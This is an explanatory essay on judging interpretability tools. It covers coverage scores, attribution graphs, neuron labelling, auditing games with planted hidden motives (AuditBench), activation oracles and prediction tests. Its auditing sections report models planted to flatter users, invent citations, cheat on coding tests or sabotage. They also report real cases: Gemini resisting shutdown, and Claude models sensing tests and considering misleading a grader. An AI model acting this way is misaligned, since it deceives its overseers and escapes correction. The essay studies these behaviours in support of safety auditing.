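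None of these figures shows which behaviours the explanation accounts for. Behavioural coverage does this by counting prompts. Given $n$ prompts that the researchers did not use to build the explanation,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{the explanation passes its test on prompt } i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) supplies such a figure for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its method looks for small groups of neurons that work together, without anyone choosing the behaviours beforehand, which avoids the bias towards convenient tasks in circuit research. It found thousands of groups, for jobs such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons, less than 1% of a layer, passed tests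 of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of held-out prompts.

That figure is low, even though the test is lenient in one respect, since a prompt counts if a group passes within a single layer. But it is only a lower bound on what people could explain, because a behaviour that takes a thousand neurons may still be understandable. For someone worried about deception, the choice of prompts is a larger problem, because a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations hardly affects the average.

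### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how a model got from one prompt to its next token. These graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, come with coverage scores for each answer.

To make one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one place in the network, while a transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input, using a large dictionary of features. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in all, which is 16 for every MLP neuron in the model.

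The researchers then run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Because the transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, they add whatever it missed as "error nodes", so that the result matches the original model exactly. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern from the original run. This makes the effect of each part on the next linear, so the contributions add up. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output, and each connection has a strength.

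Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. Scale the strengths so that the connections into each node add up to 1, and let $I_v$ be the total influence of node $v$ on the output along all paths, with the output itself counting as 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence that starts from the prompt and not from an error:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_v}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_v + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_v}.$$

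The completeness score looks at each step separately. If $e_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from errors, then

$$K = \frac{\sum_v I_v\,(1-e_v)}{\sum_v I_v},$$

summed over the features and the output. Consider a graph with one feature. The output gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the tokens and 25% from another error node. The influence that starts from tokens is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the errors supply the remaining 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. It is higher because it gives credit for explained steps on a path that begins with an error.

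Neither score covers attention. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why each head attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, a large part of the mechanism is some heads controlling where others attend, so a graph could score 1 on both measures and still leave out that part.

A good score also does not guarantee that anyone understands the graph. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is also a measure of behavioural coverage, judged by the researchers' own satisfaction. It is probably the more useful number for anyone planning to use the method, although a different team with different prompts could easily get a different one.

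### Labelling every neuron

All the dictionary methods explain an approximation of the network. Neurons are part of the network itself, so researchers who work with them have no reconstruction error. Dictionaries also offer less of an advantage than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Polysemanticity put people off neurons, and the best-known figure for how bad it is comes from OpenAI.

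In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read texts marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and real activations, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the neuron's variance that the explanation captures. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

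Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind that project and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed his position on 15 October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, he argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers, including him, had misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's leading example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, presented the neuron as having two unrelated meanings, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its activation. This is what one would expect from a detector for pointed shapes, not from one for cats and cars.

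Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then gains related ones. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both also involved "pr" words.

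He then estimated how common such neurons are. He examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with the help of current AI tools, and about 70% had one main meaning. The essay also gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi: roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models, and for models with trillions of parameters such as Kimi K3, and has promised a technical companion paper.

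A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In GPT-2 a neuron's activation is almost never far below zero, so only the positive end matters much. Newer models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, either of which can be negative, so the same neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. The audit evaluates the two ends separately.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not two readings on one scale

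Mowshowitz thinks the essay is good work but says it does not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures are based on different models, units, judges and standards.

| Year | What people counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ordinary MLP neurons in Anthropic's language models | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| 2023 | all neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation captures over half of the variance | 1.7% |
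| 2026 | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | one main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes the work behind the 2022 figure. That figure shows that shares in the tens of percent were possible long before the essay if the standard was a person's quick judgement. The share also depends on the architecture, since it rose to 60% when Anthropic changed each neuron's activation function. That gain may have been partly illusory, because the change seems to have made some features easier to read while hiding others more deeply. The share of readable neurons could therefore rise without more of the computation becoming readable.

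The comparison within GPT-2 XL at least holds the model fixed, and a random sample of 500 puts the figure within about four percentage points. But the standards are very different. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies the texts on which a neuron is most active but predicts its activity poorly on other texts, giving a correlation of 0.6. The explanation captures 36% of the variance and fails the 2023 test, yet the neuron may still have one main meaning. The test could also fail because GPT-4 explained a clear neuron poorly, or predicted the activity badly from a good explanation. The 1.7% was therefore not a good estimate of how many neurons are understandable. Even so, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata describes it as the result on the project's most generous measure, and notes that the 2026 figures also depend on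 thresholds.

Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the figure a little. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the standard itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, several of its examples still look polysemantic, and the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

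Cammarata thinks the strict definition addresses the wrong question. He would view a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because the network treats them as similar and grouping them probably causes it no problems. He thinks "polysemantic" often means only that nobody has found a good explanation for the neuron yet. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

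This is a reasonable answer about how networks work, but it makes the 90% harder to interpret. Almost any list of things has something in common if we are free to choose the description. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and points out that Italy produces all of them. That could be a real insight or a coincidence found by looking hard enough. We can tell which by using the description to predict new cases, as with the dobermann and the snail.

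*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses an automated test of this kind. A language model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses only that description to sort 20 new texts, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Guessing would get half of them right. Over 100 random neurons, accuracy averaged about 0.61 for an ordinary transformer and 0.87 for a design in which only a few neurons can be active at once. This test is easier than the one from 2023, because the description has to predict only whether a neuron fires, not how strongly. Ordinary neurons still scored only a little above chance, which suggests that short automatic descriptions miss much of what they do, at least in that model. The test does not show whether a careful person could write better descriptions. Running it on the poles in Qwen3-32B would do more to resolve the dispute than further argument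 over what counts as one meaning.

### What labels leave out

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. A network computes with many neurons at once, so a list of what each one responds to doesn't explain what they do together. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The problem is large in practice, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and therefore more than a trillion pairs of them.

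In his essay, Cammarata answers this by comparing interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved entry restricts the ones that cross it. If that is right, explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the part one cares about, because every explanation has to fit with its neighbours. He would map everything first and look for deception afterwards, since deception probably consists of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to search for. He says he now thinks of neurons more as gates that control what passes through the network than as names for things. He is an unusually committed supporter of the coverage view, but he labels the claim that coverage might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

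Cammarata's demonstration uses a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, which leads from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", but it answers "Simba" when a group of 18 neurons is removed. The essay prompted an experiment that gives some evidence on combinations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. Yavuz used three smaller models and similar two-step questions, picked 12 neurons for each question, and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model came to prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and it never did so when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

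Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, with only about 1% of pairs having a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. This is mildly reassuring for people who want to understand a network one neuron at a time, but Yavuz tested short factual questions and small groups of neurons chosen for their strong individual effects.

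The small size of the groups is less reassuring. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody understands yet are between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. If a handful of neurons can change an answer, a harmful mechanism could easily fit among the unexplained poles. The separate subsets with the same effect also raise again the problem that the completeness test for the GPT-2 circuit was meant to catch.

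Yavuz also found 12 neurons that could easily be mistaken for stores of facts about capital cities. In a small model answering questions about capitals, setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed a constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that the signal held information about any particular city. A coverage score that counts a neuron as explained once ablating it has an effect would have counted all 12.

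### The same scores on random weights

A coverage score should be low when there is nothing to explain. One can check this with a transformer that has the same architecture as a trained model but random weights. It has learned nothing, so any structure a tool finds in it comes from the input text or the architecture.

When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on such networks, the measures of reconstruction and the automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature were similar to those for trained transformers. In their paper, revised in January 2026, they argue that the usual averages cannot show whether a particular dictionary has captured features that come from learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find only artefacts, and some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation.

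The likely reason is that text itself has plenty of structure. Any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and a random network may largely preserve this pattern. A feature for the word "bank" then needs no training, since different words start out as different vectors. It would get a clear label and a high score whether or not the network was trained. Random layers may also create some of this structure.

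Coverage of a trained model should therefore be compared with coverage of a copy that has random weights, rather than with zero. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance in the trained model and another explains 78% in the random copy, the 80% is hardly evidence about what the model learned. The copy has to have the same architecture, because a different one might preserve more or less of the structure in its input.

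Loss recovered and behavioural coverage are less exposed to this problem. A random network predicts text no better than chance, so ablating its activations makes it hardly any worse, and there is almost no performance to recover. These two measures have also given less encouraging results so far, the 10% of compute for GPT-4 and the 10.3% of prompts for Llama. The 90% for Qwen3-32B rests on people and AI tools judging what neurons respond to, and a neuron with random weights also responds to something. Giving the same judges both the trained model and a copy with random weights, without telling them which was which, would show how often they find one main job in an untrained neuron.

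## The view that maturity is success in audits and practical tasks

On the audit view, the tools for an architecture are mature when their users can find out what they need to know. A company deciding whether to release a model, for example, needs to know whether the model will deceive people or sabotage their work. It has little use for the percentage of neurons that have labels.

A team can measure success in an audit by training a specific behaviour into a model and checking the auditors' answers against it. Coverage, or how much of a network the tools explain, can't be checked this way because nobody knows what a full explanation of a network would contain.

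In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, picks those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measures progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a goal nobody can test yet.

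The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores such as loss recovered, but learned little about whether the method was useful. They learned more by trying it on tasks. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

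One of those simpler methods is steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations or subtracts one from them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about ordinary use. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

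In the team's other main example, the researchers didn't look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority. The model then complied every time. The investigation succeeded, but it is no evidence that the tools for looking inside Gemini are mature. Anyone who judges maturity by success at practical tasks therefore has to check how much of the success came from the tools.

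### Trojans in image models

Some of the first tests of this kind used image models. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is a link between a trigger and a wrong answer. A smiley-face sticker made the network classify a photograph as "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene often made it choose "cicada". For other trojans, the trigger was the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

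The researchers used nine tools to draw pictures of what the network associated with each wrong answer. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 each saw the pictures from one tool, and a tenth group saw them all. People who saw pictures from a single tool chose correctly no more than 50% of the time on average, and no single tool worked for the style trojans. Showing all the pictures together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

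Feature pictures had existed for convolutional networks since 2014, so on the view that maturity is a series of firsts, these tools had long passed the first milestone. Yet there was no compelling evidence that one common way of drawing them helped people. Drawing neurons inside the network also worked less well than drawing the output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues tested another 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Their task was easier because they received images that already contained the trigger, but most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

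### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model that had a hidden motive instead of a trigger. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model and describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The motive concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns. Marks and colleagues invented a research paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and put documents about it into the training data of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it knew about reward models, rather than only notice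 a symptom such as the chocolate.

Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

The three winning teams had the training data as well as interpretability tools, and the data may have mattered more. Later work with AI agents helps separate the two effects, because an agent can replay the game from the same starting point many times, whereas people can play only once before they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, a single agent won 13% of the time, and a group that pooled its findings won 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder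 trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

### The gain over a black-box baseline

The score that matters for a tool is its gain:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success with the tool}) - P(\text{success without it}),$$

where the second term is the black-box baseline and both auditors have the same skill, time and computing budget.

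Suppose there are 100 models, each with one planted behaviour. An auditor with a new tool spends ten hours on each model and identifies 70 of the behaviours. Another auditor, who only chats with the models, spends two hours on each and identifies 45. The difference of 25 percentage points could come from the tool or from the extra time. If the second auditor also identifies 70 when given ten hours per model, the tool has not improved the success rate.

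A tool that gives no gain on its own can still be useful in combination with chat. For example, an auditor with the tool and an auditor with only chat might each find 70 behaviours in ten hours. If 50 of those behaviours are the same, the two find 90 between them. The fair comparison is with two chat-only auditors who also spend ten hours each. If those two find 78, the tool adds 12 behaviours to a joint audit.

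### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured gains on 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours. One flatters its users, another invents citations about AI safety, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing the model, then training the model not to confess with one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

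The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could chat with the model in every attempt. It submitted ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct.

| Added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 35.5% | – |
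| Model continues raw text, with a helper | no | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper | no | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with a helper | no | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much the agent itself wrote but did not count the output of its tools, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

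Tools that read or change activations did best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped with particular behaviours but provided little benefit overall on any type of model.

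One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The chat-only agent identified this in one of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised the number to eight, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box techniques with a helper reached 15. The oracles therefore added 13 successes over the chat-only agent but none over those two techniques.

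Petri, for example, could help in combination with other tools even though its average gain is negative. Agents given its summaries identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they noticed a concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. The summaries seem to have distracted them from questions they would otherwise have asked.

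A tool can find a good clue and still score low. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, but it might also have caught the cheating through chat, which would raise the baseline. The gain from a tool can therefore change as agents improve, even if the tool and the architecture stay the same.

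Some researchers think judging tools this way is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that under this standard, work survives if it beats black-box methods, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post makes a related point by imagining Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and says a proxy task can be a test of a prediction from a proposed explanation. The objection is a good reason to fund research without an immediate practical use, but a weaker reason to call a tool mature before it helps anyone.

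### Turning activations into text

Agents struggle with long lists of features, so a tool that describes activations in plain language might help. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record an activation vector $v$ from the original model and give the oracle a question with a placeholder token in front. At the placeholder, they scale $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ and add it:

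$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the model received, and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle must give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 models helped a user guess a particular word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used the models' internals did so 4% of the time. The oracle beat the earlier internal methods on all three kinds of secret, but matched or beat the best black-box method on only two.

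A correct answer from an oracle can still be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text, which an auditor could have read directly. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on the biographies of 100 invented people and then giving them only a name. The oracle had to report facts that were not in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Copies of the open models without oracle training scored 5%. The oracles were detecting some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They are also not trained to express doubt, so they often answer when they have little evidence.

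Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no question. They consist of two copies of the model. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation into a few hundred words, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from those words alone. Training reduces the average error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

The finished versions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The formula doesn't require the words to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. The verbaliser therefore starts out already trained to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts.

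This helps explain how the tool can state things that the model did not represent. The verbaliser is itself a language model and can guess. If an activation represents Korean court history, the verbaliser might name a king who appears nowhere in the text. Training may penalise this error only slightly, because the king's name still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated ones. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

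Anyone can check claims about the input by reading it, but claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check. The researchers tested some of these by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the verbaliser's text did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the text described something the model was using, though the original behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

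The method also helped in the 2025 auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The gain disappeared when agents could search the part of the training data that held the planted documents, because the search worked well on its own.

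Even the nine points may be an overestimate. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but no mention of reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, although they checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

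An audit with a success rate of 15% also provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. By the formula used earlier for partial searches, that result would lower the probability of a hidden motive from 10% to only 8.6%. With a success rate of 58%, the best in AuditBench, the probability would fall to 4.5%.

### Planted problems and natural ones

These calculations assume that a natural problem is as easy to find as a planted one, but natural problems are probably harder to find. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as especially strong associations. In language models, training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of the network, while a problem that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues mixed general conversations into their training data to reduce this effect, but they still describe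 their tests as simplified and narrow. However, a natural problem that shows up in everyday conversation could be easier to catch than a behaviour someone had deliberately hidden.

AuditBench could not measure how often agents raise false alarms about harmless models, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. Labelling the five models at random would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, so this was probably not luck. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to saboteurs without such training.

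Success on known types of problem is even weaker evidence about unknown types. Suppose a tool caught all 14 behaviours in AuditBench every time. If the next type of problem were a random draw from the same pool, the tool's chance of missing it could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level, since $0.81^{14} \approx 0.05$. The next type is not a random draw, because researchers can only plant problems they have thought of. Amodei's target of detecting most model problems has the same difficulty, because nobody can show that a tool meets it without some idea of how many problems there are. In October 2026 the outside evaluator METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Barez and colleagues list the reliability of proxies among the field's open problems.

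The same caution applies to a change of architecture. In AuditBench, training the same Llama model in a different way was enough to make a helpful tool harmful. AuditBench and the 2025 game both used transformers. Researchers have planted false answers in Mamba and in RWKV, another design with a fixed-size memory, but that is much narrower than a test with 14 behaviours and an auditor free to investigate as it chooses. Running AuditBench on a Mamba model would be a direct way to apply the audit view to a new architecture. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders might be good tools to try first, since they need the model's activations and a trainable copy of the model, but no attention heads.

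### Problems that nobody planted

The best reply to these doubts is that interpretability tools have already helped with problems in real models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on one of these conversations, and the text it produced referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply switched language. This made them suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

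The team also investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results its tools returned. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph, produced by a different method, supported this.

In both cases, people had already noticed the behaviour from the outside, and the tools helped to explain it. That is useful, but Amodei's target is about detection. Another common example is the odd "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in Claude 4 models. It was also noticed from the outside, by a red-teaming agent that held hundreds of conversations, so it counts in favour of black-box audits.

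Hidden awareness of being tested is a better example of detection from the inside. Anthropic reports that the autoencoder's text showed signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never said it suspected a test. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool also revealed signs that the model was privately considering how to mislead a grader after breaking a rule in a training task.

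These findings are hard to dismiss as artefacts of planting, but they do not provide a success rate, because nobody knows what the tools missed. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected the suspicion, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. The autoencoder did not detect the suspicion even in tokens next to the open statement.

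In a companion post, the team at Google DeepMind accepts that interpretability is weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore looks for evidence about particular suspicious actions, such as whether a model that introduced a security flaw was scheming or confused, rather than trying to prove that a model is aligned. A tool can be very good at such investigations and still not let anyone rule out problems they haven't thought to look for.

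## The view that maturity is the power to predict and prove what a model will do

On the most demanding view of maturity, the tools for an architecture must make it possible to predict or prove what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Ruling out problems that nobody has thought of requires this knowledge. The view is attractive for comparing architectures because its test doesn't depend on which tool produced an explanation, or on whether the explanation mentions neurons, features or heads. The test therefore makes as much sense for Mamba, which has no attention heads, as for a transformer.

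### A standard that names no method

Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, argued that behavioural tests are a poor way to check whether a model's aims are safe, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detects a test. Barez and colleagues say the same of red-teaming and safety training. Hubinger worried less about tests of ability, because a developer can usually bring out a hidden skill by training the model on tasks that need it. Training doesn't expose a model that pretends to have good aims, because the pretence already scores well. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) returns to this distinction.

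He proposed testing the developer's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to show that it knows what kind of model it got and why, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable. He wanted the measure to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures without prescribing a method, and he said explicitly that he was not asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability.

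He did not have such a measure, and he found faults in the candidates. The useless explanation that the whole model matters for every behaviour would pass causal scrubbing. Auditing games measure how good tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model, though this matters less when the question is how mature the tools are. He saw some appeal in prediction, since the main fear is that a model will stop cooperating in new situations where it no longer has to. But he doubted that skill at forecasts people can check would carry over to the forecasts that matter. Someone could also forecast a model's behaviour by training a similar model and watching it, without learning how either one works.

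### Forecasts with and without an explanation

Researchers have since turned prediction into a score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a test with two phases. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and forecasts the answer to the related question. The predictor then gets an explanation of the first answer and forecasts again. As in an audit, the gain is the success rate with help minus the rate without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also report a normalised gain. If $A$ is the share of correct forecasts, it is

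$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 1 if the explanation makes every forecast correct, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the forecasts less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and another model forecasts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects. Five other models made the forecasts, with and without the tested model's explanation of its first answer. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised forecasting accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of 34.7%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

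These results are encouraging for anyone who reads models' explanations, but most of the gain did not depend on access to the model. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other four families. An outsider with only the question and the answer can therefore supply roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

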